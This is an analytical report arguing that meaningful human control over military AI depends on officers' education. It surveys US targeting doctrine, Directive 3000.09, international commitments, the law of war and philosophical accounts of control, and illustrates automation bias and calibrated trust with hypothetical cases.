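# Officer education and expertise as a condition of meaningful human control over military AI

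## Officers, military AI and the argument about training

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, predict when equipment will break down and find targets. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, counts all these uses as military AI, along with cyber operations and weapons that fire on their own. Governments that field such systems usually promise that people will keep making the decisions. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, Pentagon strategy documents give AI a supporting role and leave decisions with military leaders and authorised personnel.

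The value of that assurance depends on those people. A common arrangement is the *human in the loop*, in which a person must approve each action before the system carries it out. But someone who approves every strike without the means to judge any of them has very little control. Treaty negotiators and ethicists often ask for *meaningful human control*, a stricter standard that requires humans to have enough understanding of a use of force, influence over it and responsibility for it.

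### Weapons that select, software that recommends

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (apply force to) targets without further action by its operator. Many warships carry one called a close-in weapon system, a gun that in its automatic mode tracks an incoming missile and fires at it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that sensors measure something such as heat, speed or shape, and the weapon fires when the readings match a generalised "target profile". The person who switched it on cannot know in advance exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. An autonomous weapon does not need AI, and even a landmine meets the definition. Most autonomous weapons in use today attack missiles, radars or warships, away from civilians and with a human supervisor who can call off the attack.

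A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action, which a person then accepts or rejects. One example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to speed up targeting in the 2026 war against Iran. Such software may describe (these shapes are vehicles), predict (the column will cross here) or recommend (strike this one first), according to Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that the software can also help with nearly any other military decision that rests on large amounts of mixed data.

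For Blanchard and Bruun, a central difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is how an error leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier attacks the bus unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes no harm until a person believes the output and acts on it. A commander therefore has to forecast what an autonomous weapon will do before activating it, and the ICRC holds that this judgment must cover every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. The user of a decision-support system has to scrutinise one output at a time, often with more waiting.

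Whether a person makes the decision to fire can depend on a weapon's setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has picked out, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The same crew may work in either mode, so it makes little sense to prepare officers for only one.

### Who stands between the output and the strike

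If software searching satellite images flags a warehouse as a probable missile store, several people have decisions to make before anyone attacks it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an edition of the US doctrine on choosing and striking targets, describes fairly fully who they are.

The commander has already set the objectives, the priorities and the criteria for identifying a target. Intelligence analysts then open a file on the warehouse and work out what it is and what it does for the enemy. If they might easily have mistaken its function, or if civilians may use it too, the commander can ask the wider intelligence agencies to check. This check, called vetting, is optional because the agencies could not cope with every target. Their answer clarifies the uncertainty but does not bind the commander. In the next step, validation, a board or the operations staff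 decides whether the warehouse fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when the military may use force.

Targeting staff choose an aimpoint and a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The U.S. Air Force doctrine *Targeting* treats these estimates as aids to whoever approves the target and warns that small changes in circumstances can shift them a great deal. A legal adviser reviews the selection and advises on the law but does not make the decision. The commander or a delegate approves the list of targets. Finally, the operator, such as a pilot or a missile crew, must identify the object before firing and keep watching for any change that bears on the decision.

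The same doctrine allows much quicker coordination for targets that appear suddenly, and a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may find, identify, strike and assess a target itself. A few people then have a few minutes to make judgments that a whole headquarters would otherwise share.

AI can enter this chain at almost any point, and what people see of it depends on their role. The analyst may see the image and the software's confidence score, while the commander may see the warehouse only as one line in a list, with no sign that a machine proposed it. An analyst therefore needs to know how the software fails on this sort of image, and a commander needs to know enough to ask where the line came from and who checked it. Many analysts and console operators are enlisted personnel or civilians, though officers supervise them and usually hold the power to approve.

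### How officers learn

*Professional military education* (PME) is the schooling officers receive throughout their careers, from academy to staff college to war college. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Officer Professional Military Education Policy* (2024) divides it into five levels for US forces. The ranks below are Army ranks.

| Level | Rank | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-commissioning | Cadet | Basic awareness of the armed services |
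| Primary | Second lieutenant to captain | Specialised skills and tactics within one service |
| Intermediate | Major | Conducting operations and campaigns |
| Senior | Lieutenant colonel and colonel | Developing and carrying out military strategy |
| General and flag officer | Brigadier general and above | Leadership across services, agencies and allies |

An officer becomes a major roughly ten years after commissioning, so the majors who serve on targeting staffs in 2026 left their academies well before the current generation of AI existed. If only the academies teach a new course on AI, two decades or more will pass before the generals who approve target lists have taken it.

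Officers learn through training as well as this sort of schooling. *Training* prepares them for known tasks on a given system, while *education* prepares them to judge situations nobody foresaw. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the two as separate activities that need close coordination. A Patriot crew trains on the console until it can work through the engagement drill under pressure. Education ought to help when the drill is not enough, such as when a radar track fits the profile of a missile but the officer has some reason to doubt that it is one. The Joint Chiefs list the ability to "respond to surprise and uncertainty" among the attributes they want officers to acquire, but add that schooling alone cannot produce these attributes.

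*AI literacy* is general knowledge of what AI systems do, how they fail and when to use them, but not the skill to build them. It is closer to education than to training because it is not tied to one product. *Skill decay* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, here because a machine has taken over the task. An analyst who once read images unaided, but for three years has only confirmed what software finds, may no longer be able to catch its mistakes, so a certificate earned before those three years is weak evidence of current ability.

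### Too much trust, too little, and about enough

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), which reports a study of American cadets, distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an analyst reports a warehouse as a missile store because the software flagged it, although the images show grain trucks at the doors. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. A watch officer who counts on software to announce approaching drones may stop looking at the raw radar picture and miss a drone that the software failed to detect.

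Operators can accept a bad recommendation for reasons other than bias. As Kahn and colleagues point out, standing procedures may require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with whoever wrote the procedures, and teaching the operator about cognitive bias would not fix it.

The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice when it is correct or more reliable than one's own judgment. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment. Measuring human control by how often people overrule the software would wrongly count this case as a success.

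The goal is *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current conditions warrants. A drone crew with calibrated trust relies on its vehicle-recognition software over open desert in daylight, where tests have shown that it works, and checks by eye over a snowbound city, where nobody has tested it. A crew that doubted the software everywhere would make fewer errors of commission but would also reject much correct advice. To calibrate its trust, the crew has to know something about the conditions in which the system fails and recognize when they arise.

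### The argument

If people's reliance on a machine has to match their knowledge of it, then a rule that requires human judgment also seems to require that those people be educated. This argument has four premises.

1. The rules make acceptable military use of AI depend on human judgment.
2. Judgment amounts to control only if the person exercising it has certain competencies.
3. Ordinary officer experience does not supply those competencies, so armed forces must teach them and keep them up.
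4. Armed forces do not teach them to enough of the people who need them.

Human control over military AI is therefore often nominal, because the person with the authority to accept or reject what the machine does or proposes could not tell a good output from a bad one when it mattered.

The claim about the rules can be checked by reading the texts. The ICRC takes the law of war to require that the humans who plan, decide on or carry out an attack determine its lawfulness themselves, and adds in a submission to the United Nations that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. National policies can be looser. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that does not require a human to approve each engagement. The details to look for in each text are who must judge, when, and whether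 the text is binding. A rule that a state could satisfy entirely by testing the weapon in advance would count against the claim, at least for the operator.

Whether judgment without competence can still be control is partly a philosophical question, and philosophers who have written on control differ on the role of knowledge in it. Evidence also helps: accident reports can show what a person lacked when a decision went wrong, and experiments can show whether better-informed people in the same position decide better. But unless someone specifies the "certain competencies" beforehand, any bad outcome will look like proof that one was missing, and the premise cannot be refuted.

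Much of the dispute is likely to be about whether officers' ordinary experience prepares them to use AI. Officers learn to weigh doubtful reports and decide under pressure, and those habits may well carry over to software. Kahn and colleagues set out two possibilities before testing them. Officers might defer to AI because the average officer lacks the technical background to see its risks, or military schooling might make them warier than civilians. The strongest evidence would come from teaching some officers about AI and not others of similar rank and experience, comparing how sensibly the two groups rely on it, and testing them again a year later to see what has lasted. Comparing officers with civilians gives weaker evidence because the two groups differ in many ways besides schooling.

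The claim about teaching needs evidence from curricula, classroom hours, enrolment figures, audits and test results. A course catalogue shows that a school offers a subject, but not whether anyone learned it. The number of graduates means little unless compared with the number of analysts, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders who handle AI outputs. Some of the relevant instruction takes place inside units and is classified, so soldiers may know more than the public record suggests.

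Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion depends on a further assumption that nothing else makes up for what the individual lacks. A commander who knows little about machine learning may have a staff officer who knows a lot, and a well-designed system may operate only under conditions its makers have tested. In such cases, competence lies more in the chain of command or the system's design than in any one person. The argument also treats education as necessary for control, but not sufficient. An officer who understands the software perfectly but has ten seconds and no access to the underlying images still cannot judge its output.

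## What rules on human judgment say about training

The United States probably has the most detailed official rules on who may use an autonomous weapon and what preparation they need. The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the whole department, including the services that buy weapons and the commands that use them in combat. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without going to Congress.

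### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Under the directive's best-known clause, engineers must design a weapon so that the people who command or operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Strictly, this is a requirement on the weapon. A manufacturer could meet it with a console that would let a competent person stop a bad engagement, regardless of who actually operates it. If the directive contained only this clause, the department could comply by testing hardware alone.

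Other clauses require training, doctrine and procedures specific to each system. The under secretary for personnel and readiness oversees training policy, but the heads of the services do most of the work. They must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that operators can exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. They must also set up training, and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works and what its limits are in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

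For a Patriot battery, this means the Army has to certify the crew at the console. The Army must also train a commander who decides whether the battery runs in auto-fire mode but never operates it. That training is meant to make the commander understand the mode, but nobody has to certify that it did. Even for the crew, the certificate records only that training took place, and the directive contains no test that operators must pass.

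New kinds of autonomous weapon face a stricter check. Before one enters service, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that its interface, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment, and that operators and commanders use the training. This senior review has large exemptions. It does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It also does not apply to supervised weapons, such as a warship's close-in gun, that engage equipment rather than people to defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in an urgent military need. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports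 that by 2022 no part of the department had even tried to take a weapon through the review. The directive therefore left the services to vouch for their own training on the weapons that troops used in the policy's first ten years.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, a new exception that does not appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Software that cues or ranks targets as part of a weapon still falls under the directive. A separate program that sends a headquarters a ranked list of targets, as Maven can, appears to fall outside it, and so do the people who read that list, which means its training duties would not apply to them. Only the department's 2020 AI ethics principles, which the directive reproduces, would cover them. Under those principles, "relevant personnel" should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology".

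CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that this boundary is in the wrong place. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its function, selecting and engaging targets, but people still take this to mean the drone or missile rather than the software that directs it. CSIS would extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Read literally, that would still exclude a decision-support system that waits for a person's approval.

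### Appropriate judgment without a human in the loop

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each strike. It includes a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, and a rule that required a human in the loop would forbid those weapons.

The judgment can come before the decision to fire any particular shot. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that by human judgment it meant human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A ship's captain who switches the close-in gun to automatic because missiles are inbound and no friendly aircraft are near has exercised judgment in this sense, even though nobody approves the individual shots. This makes the captain's knowledge more important. When a person must approve each shot,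 they have a second chance to notice a mistake, but a captain who misunderstands what the automatic gun will fire at may not get one.

Senior officers have misread the policy in public, and CSIS documented two cases from 2021. In February, Colonel Marc Pelini, who headed capabilities and requirements in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. In April, General Mike Murray, the four-star commander of Army Futures Command, described the same requirement for lethal force against people and said he thought it was "well within our current policies". CSIS pointed out that no Pentagon policy contained such a requirement and that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the directive. The phrase is also absent from the 2023 version.

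Two quotations can't show how common this misunderstanding was among officers, and Murray may partly have been describing a personal limit. Both officers also erred on the side of more human control. But both had jobs that involved deciding what equipment the Army needed, and Pelini thought the policy prohibited something that it allowed, and even exempted from senior review, in his own field of counter-drone defence. The confusion has persisted. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The two officers' remarks are evidence about knowledge of policy, which is easier to teach than knowledge of how a particular system fails.

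### Changes to the directive up to December 2026

The 2023 revision changed the training duties very little. The 2012 text already included the operator's certificate and the periodic review of training. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. The revision did add a small but relevant requirement that training be "applicable to the system in question". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new definition of an autonomous weapon replaces "human operator" with "operator", although the glossary defines an operator as a person.

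In 2026 it became less clear whether the requirement for appropriate human judgment still applied. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo to speed up the adoption of AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement. Later documents suggest that it remained. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive, which would make little sense if the directive's central clause had already been removed. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the directive as existing procedure, worried that a rapid revision might curtail commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

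The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, until early September, and required a review every year after that. In early December, the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest published. The memorandum also ordered an AI curriculum for national security within 120 days. The curriculum must train "relevant personnel" to use AI systems in line with the applicable guidance and keep them literate in the technology's current capabilities and limitations. This order is not limited to weapons, so it could cover the analysts and targeting staff whom the directive leaves out. The memorandum does not define which personnel are relevant or how literate they must become.

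Congress may go further than the directive, which requires that the design allow human judgment. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The detailed requirements that follow mostly concern the equipment, including a means of stopping the system, monitoring data for its controllers and records of how it selected targets. A separate provision would have the Pentagon study how AI use affects the retention of essential military skills. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate language would pass the full Congress.

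### Commitments beyond the Pentagon

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. Its clause on training fits the argument of this report better than anything in the directive. The clause calls on states to train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand" its capabilities and limitations, can make judgments suited to the context, and can mitigate the risk of automation bias. It applies to all military AI, including decision-support systems, and it covers commanders who approve a target list without using the software themselves. But the declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

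The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. This joint service publication sets rules for the ministry and the armed forces, and it turns the five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022 into requirements for the teams that develop and use AI. One of those principles is understanding. Under the 2022 policy, the understanding a person needs depends on their role. One user may need only a general sense of what AI does badly, while another must know how a particular system performs and how it can fail. The policy also requires personnel to be suitably trained and competent. Competence is a stricter condition than training, since someone can complete a course without becoming competent. The people in charge of a particular system decide what counts as competence in using it. JSP 936 also requires defence organisations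 to appoint senior officers who are responsible for AI ethics.

The UN expert talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the expert group agreed a report that lists "appropriate training and instructions for human operators" among the measures states should take when necessary. By 2025 the chair's draft of a possible agreement used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, reports that over 70 states at the session of 2–6 March 2026 supported a binding standard, either in those terms or as "meaningful human control". The group works by consensus, so a few states can block a binding standard even if most states support it. The group was due to report to the treaty's review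 conference in November 2026.

A state can support meaningful human control without supporting a duty to train, because it might expect to meet the standard by restricting where a weapon operates and for how long. The 2023 report treats training and such limits as separate measures and does not rank them.

### What the law of war already demands

Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on the protection of civilians in war, binds more than 170 states. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts some of its rules as customary law. Five of the protocol's articles are most relevant to officers who use AI, although none of them refers to machines.

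Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians low, and to refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. These duties fall on people, as the ICRC stresses, so the protocol supports the first premise more directly than the Pentagon's design clause does.

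It is less clear whether Article 57 also requires those people to understand their software. Suppose a targeting officer accepts a program's label of "missile store" without knowing that the program confuses missile stores with grain depots. If a second look at the images was possible, one can argue that the officer failed to do everything feasible. But states generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, and the law judges an officer on the information reasonably available at the time. The officer's defender could reply that the officer had no reason to look again because nobody had warned of the confusion with grain depots. On this reading, poor training would lower the standard the officer has to meet. The better reading is probably that the state must also take feasible precautions, which would include telling its officers about known faults, although the article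 does not state this explicitly.

Article 83 of Additional Protocol I requires states to include the study of the Geneva Conventions and the protocol in their military training, and authorities responsible for applying them in war must know the text fully. The required subject is law, so an officer could recite the rule on proportionality (the ban on excessive civilian harm) without knowing how a program estimated civilian deaths.

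Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, so a commander does not have to be a lawyer. The protocol does not require states to provide a technical adviser who could explain a model's error rate, though they may appoint one.

Under Article 87, commanders must make sure, in keeping with their level of responsibility, that their subordinates know their legal obligations. They must also prevent and report breaches. Article 86 sets out the principle of command responsibility, under which superiors answer for a subordinate's breach if they failed to do everything feasible to stop it when they knew of it or had information that should have enabled them to conclude it was happening. This gives commanders a reason to learn how their units use AI, because reports of repeated misidentifications might count as such information.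 The principle is hard to apply when the software is at fault, because a program is not a subordinate and an operator who honestly believed its wrong output may have committed no crime for the commander to answer for.

### How much training is enough

| Text | Force | Whose preparation it covers | What they must learn | Measured standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the Pentagon | Operators, with a certificate; commanders, without one | The system's functions, capabilities and limits | None |
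| NSPM-11 (2026) | Presidential order | "Relevant personnel" | Use of AI systems; current capabilities and limits | None |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Voluntary | Those who use AI or approve its use | Capabilities, limits and automation bias | None |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Binding within UK defence | Personnel who work with AI | Understanding suited to the role | Left to those in charge of each system |
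| UN expert report (2023) | Not binding | Operators | "Appropriate" training and instructions | None |
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Binding on its parties | Armed forces, especially commanders | The law of war | None |

The first premise therefore holds, but with a qualification about decision-support systems, because the firmest American rules do not apply to them and the broadest international text is voluntary. Most of these texts go beyond the premise and call for training outright. Article 57 and the directive's design clause, on their own, only presuppose a person capable of judging. None of the texts defines the minimum an officer must be able to do, whether by a figure, a test or a description, and they instead use the words "appropriate", "adequate" and "sufficiently".

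Officials can reasonably reply that training standards belong in the programme for each weapon, where instructors know the equipment. The crew of a Patriot battery and the supervisor of a group of drones need different skills, so any number of hours written into a general directive would be wrong for most systems and soon out of date. The 2023 requirement that training apply to "the system in question" follows this logic, and Army air-defence crews do qualify through graded drills. The absence of a figure in the directive therefore does not prove that units lack standards.

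This is a good argument against putting numbers in the directive, but a general rule can require a standard without fixing its level. The Department of Defense directive already does this for machines. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but does not state the thresholds. It could also require each programme to set a pass mark for operators. The department must test changes made to a weapon after it enters service to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features, but no clause requires the crew to requalify when an update changes how the system behaves. Civil aviation law sets general minimum hours for a pilot's licence and also requires a separate qualification for certain types of aircraft.

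The reply also works much better for operators than for their superiors. A Patriot crew has a Patriot training programme, but a general who approves a target list compiled with several pieces of software may not be included in the training programme for any of them.

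## Why meaningful control requires knowledge

Officials who write rules for military AI ask for "appropriate" or "sufficient" understanding, but they rarely explain why a person has to understand a machine to control it. A thought experiment makes the reason fairly clear. Someone sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb comes on. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, point out that a human fires the weapon each time, yet this is far from meaningful control. The person has no information about the target or the consequences.

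The example shows only that a person with no knowledge cannot have control. Officers who use AI know a good deal about war and something about their equipment, so the disagreement is about how much knowledge control requires and whether the person making the decision must have it personally.

### What the main accounts require

In a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre start from weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows about it only through sensors and computers, yet Horowitz and Scharre consider the pilot to be in control. They therefore reject a proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", which soldiers have lacked since at least the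 invention of the catapult.

Their own definition has three parts. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Finally, engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors must have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

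The requirement that strikes be lawful gives at least a rough measure of how much an officer needs to know. If a program tends to label grain depots as missile stores, that affects whether a strike is lawful, so the person who approves the strike needs to know about it or rely on someone who does. The mathematics inside the program usually doesn't affect lawfulness, so officers can leave it to the engineers.

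Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* as a briefing paper for delegates to the UN talks. They write that users should understand the outcome they want, the technology, and the context in which it will operate. They also ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, a chance for humans to act in time, and accountability.

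Roff and Moyes are stricter than Horowitz and Scharre about who needs the knowledge. They hold that someone must control each attack at the tactical level, because the law of war places the duty to take precautions on those who plan or decide on an attack. A general who sets the aims of a campaign cannot exercise that control for the officer who orders a particular strike. They add that a commander can predict less when a weapon operates over a larger area or stays active for longer. The same training therefore gives an officer less control over a weapon that patrols for a week than over one that attacks for ten minutes.

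*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account of such control. It draws on a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia of open spaces stops them from rescuing a person in the street fails to respond to a reason they recognise. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and its users as one such process and derive two necessary conditions for control.

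Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. They define it by what the system would do in different circumstances. If children were at the target, the system would detect them and change its behaviour, and if there were none, it would not report any. One image classifier learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. Such a system fails the tracking condition even when it classifies every picture it is given correctly.

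Their *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

Only tracing requires a person to have knowledge. Tracking applies to people and machines together, so very good software could satisfy it even if the officer who approves its output understands nothing. Even tracing is undemanding as written, since one well-informed engineer might satisfy it for a whole army. But when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss actual armed forces, they want commanders to have a sound understanding of what their autonomous weapons can and cannot do, and they doubt that a procedure can produce that understanding merely by requiring it. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon,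 whose list of what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon includes whether the enemy could tamper with the software, whether staff could switch the weapon off at once, and how well its operators have trained.

### The argument from responsibility

All three accounts draw on the *epistemic condition* of moral responsibility, the principle that people are to blame only for what they knew or should have known they were doing. This principle is the basis of an argument for the report's second premise, that exercising judgment without competence does not amount to control.

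1. A person has meaningful control over a use of force only if others could fairly blame them when it goes wrong.
2. Others can fairly blame a person for an outcome only if the person foresaw it as a possibility, or should have.
3. When a machine selects or recommends the target, foreseeing the outcome takes some knowledge of how the machine behaves and fails in the conditions at hand.
4. So a person has meaningful control only if they have that knowledge, or should have it.

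The first step of the argument concerns blame, which is different from liability. Courts sometimes make people pay for harm they could not have foreseen, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that this kind of liability requires only a causal link. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state could therefore make commanders liable for everything their software does without giving them any more control over it.

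Step 3 would be trivial for a rifle, because every soldier knows roughly how a rifle can fail. Errors are harder to predict in software that learns from examples. An experienced analyst can often guess where a tired colleague will make mistakes, but would probably not guess that the software identifies an animal as a wolf based on the snow in the picture.

The weak point in this argument is the phrase "or should have". A commander who skipped the briefing on a program's faults may be to blame for a wrongful strike because of that ignorance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the parallel case of a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink. Few people would say that the driver was in control of the car. The argument therefore shows that commanders have a duty to learn, but not that a commander who neglects this duty lacks control.

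A better argument starts from the purpose of control. If a person controls a decision, the decision should depend on the facts that person can find out. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a missile store. If the commander would also have approved it had the building been a grain depot, the commander contributed nothing to getting the target right. This argument applies the tracking test to the person instead of the whole system. It requires that the person can tell good outputs from bad ones, so a duty to have that ability is not enough. Researchers can measure the ability by giving people a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations and seeing whether they treat the two differently.

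### Three invented cases

A program that recommends strikes on missile stores might work well for most of the year but mistake grain depots for missile stores at harvest time, because lorries queue outside both.

An engineer at the headquarters knows about the harvest problem and sees a grain depot appear on the strike list, but she cannot reach the commander or stop the strike. She has the relevant knowledge but no control. Roff and Moyes would say that she has no chance to act in time, and Horowitz and Scharre would say that she makes no decision. The tracing condition is a little harder to apply because she understands the system, but it also requires that others could legitimately blame her, and it is hard to see what for. An armed force that sends only people like her on AI courses will not gain any control by doing so.

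Suppose a commander can cancel any strike and has several hours to review the original images, but has never heard of the harvest problem. The commander approves a strike that happens to hit a real missile store. The result is good, but the commander would have approved a strike on the depot just as readily.

The commander does not know about the danger and so cannot have decided to accept it, which makes this different from control exercised badly. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, argues that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls the gun and is simply negligent, but that shooter knows that bullets come down and ignores the danger. The commander does keep some control, and could spare the depot without understanding the fault by forbidding all strikes near villages, whatever the program recommends. Ignorance of a fault therefore takes away control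 over that fault but not all control, and the second premise should allow for degrees of control.

In a split team, an analyst knows about the harvest problem and a commander has the authority. If the analyst has explained the problem and the commander asks about lorries before each approval, together they would reject the depot. Horowitz and Scharre allow for this, since they do not expect everyone in the chain to have the complete picture, but they add that relying on others "does not mean blind trust".

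An analyst may know a program's limits and assume that the commander knows them too, while the commander thinks the program is better than it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost the same failure. In their example, the programmers know the machine's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the machine. The team has all the knowledge it needs, but nobody satisfies the tracing condition because no one person both understands the machine's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

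The commander in the working team knows much less than the analyst. The commander only needs to know that the program has faults, who understands them, and how that person's answer should affect the decision. The analyst needs to know which decisions depend on that answer. Most headquarters probably resemble this case more than the other two.

### What control is for

In *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* (2023), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic objects that advocates of human control often don't say what they want it for. She identifies five common purposes, including safety and responsibility, and argues that different purposes call for different institutions. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a NATO conference paper, gives similarly varied reasons for involving people, including performance, resilience, safety and legality.

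This makes it harder to argue that control always requires an educated officer. If the purpose of control is safety, and a program makes fewer mistakes than the people who check it, the money may be best spent on more testing. A moderately trained officer who keeps overruling a good program could even reduce safety. If the purpose is to have someone who can fairly take the blame, testing alone is not enough, because somebody has to knowingly accept the remaining risk. If the purpose is to respect the people under attack by having a human decide whether they die, the officer may need to know more about those people than about the program's error rate.

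Davidovic's point changes which knowledge matters and who should have it, but knowledge remains necessary, even for safety. Testers can establish that a program works in certain conditions, but someone at the headquarters still has to notice when those conditions change, such as when the harvest begins.

### Relying on the people who tested the system

Patients usually know nothing about pharmacology, but they reasonably rely on the regulator that checked their drugs. A commander could arguably rely on the people who tested a weapon in the same way, since nobody can master every device they use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this for airline pilots, who depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of those people has failed in their duty, the pilot may not be responsible for the crash.

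A commander using military AI is more like a doctor prescribing a drug than a patient taking it, because patients accept a risk to their own bodies, while commanders impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Doctors rely on the regulator to assess the trials, but they have to know what the drug is for, which patients it harms and what the first signs of trouble are. They must also recognise whether a particular patient has a condition the drug is approved to treat. Commanders must similarly judge whether they are using a system in the conditions in which engineers tested it, which is harder because an enemy has good reason to push the system outside them.

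Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots must check beforehand, or have others check, whether an aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must not make that check unreasonably difficult.

The objection is still partly right, because a commander need not understand how a program works internally or repeat the engineers' tests. But the commander does need to know what the tests covered, what they found, and whom to ask when conditions change. Delegation also works only if the testers have done their work and their findings reach the headquarters. If the harvest problem appears only in an appendix that stays with the manufacturer, the commander has no finding to rely on.

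### Control set in advance

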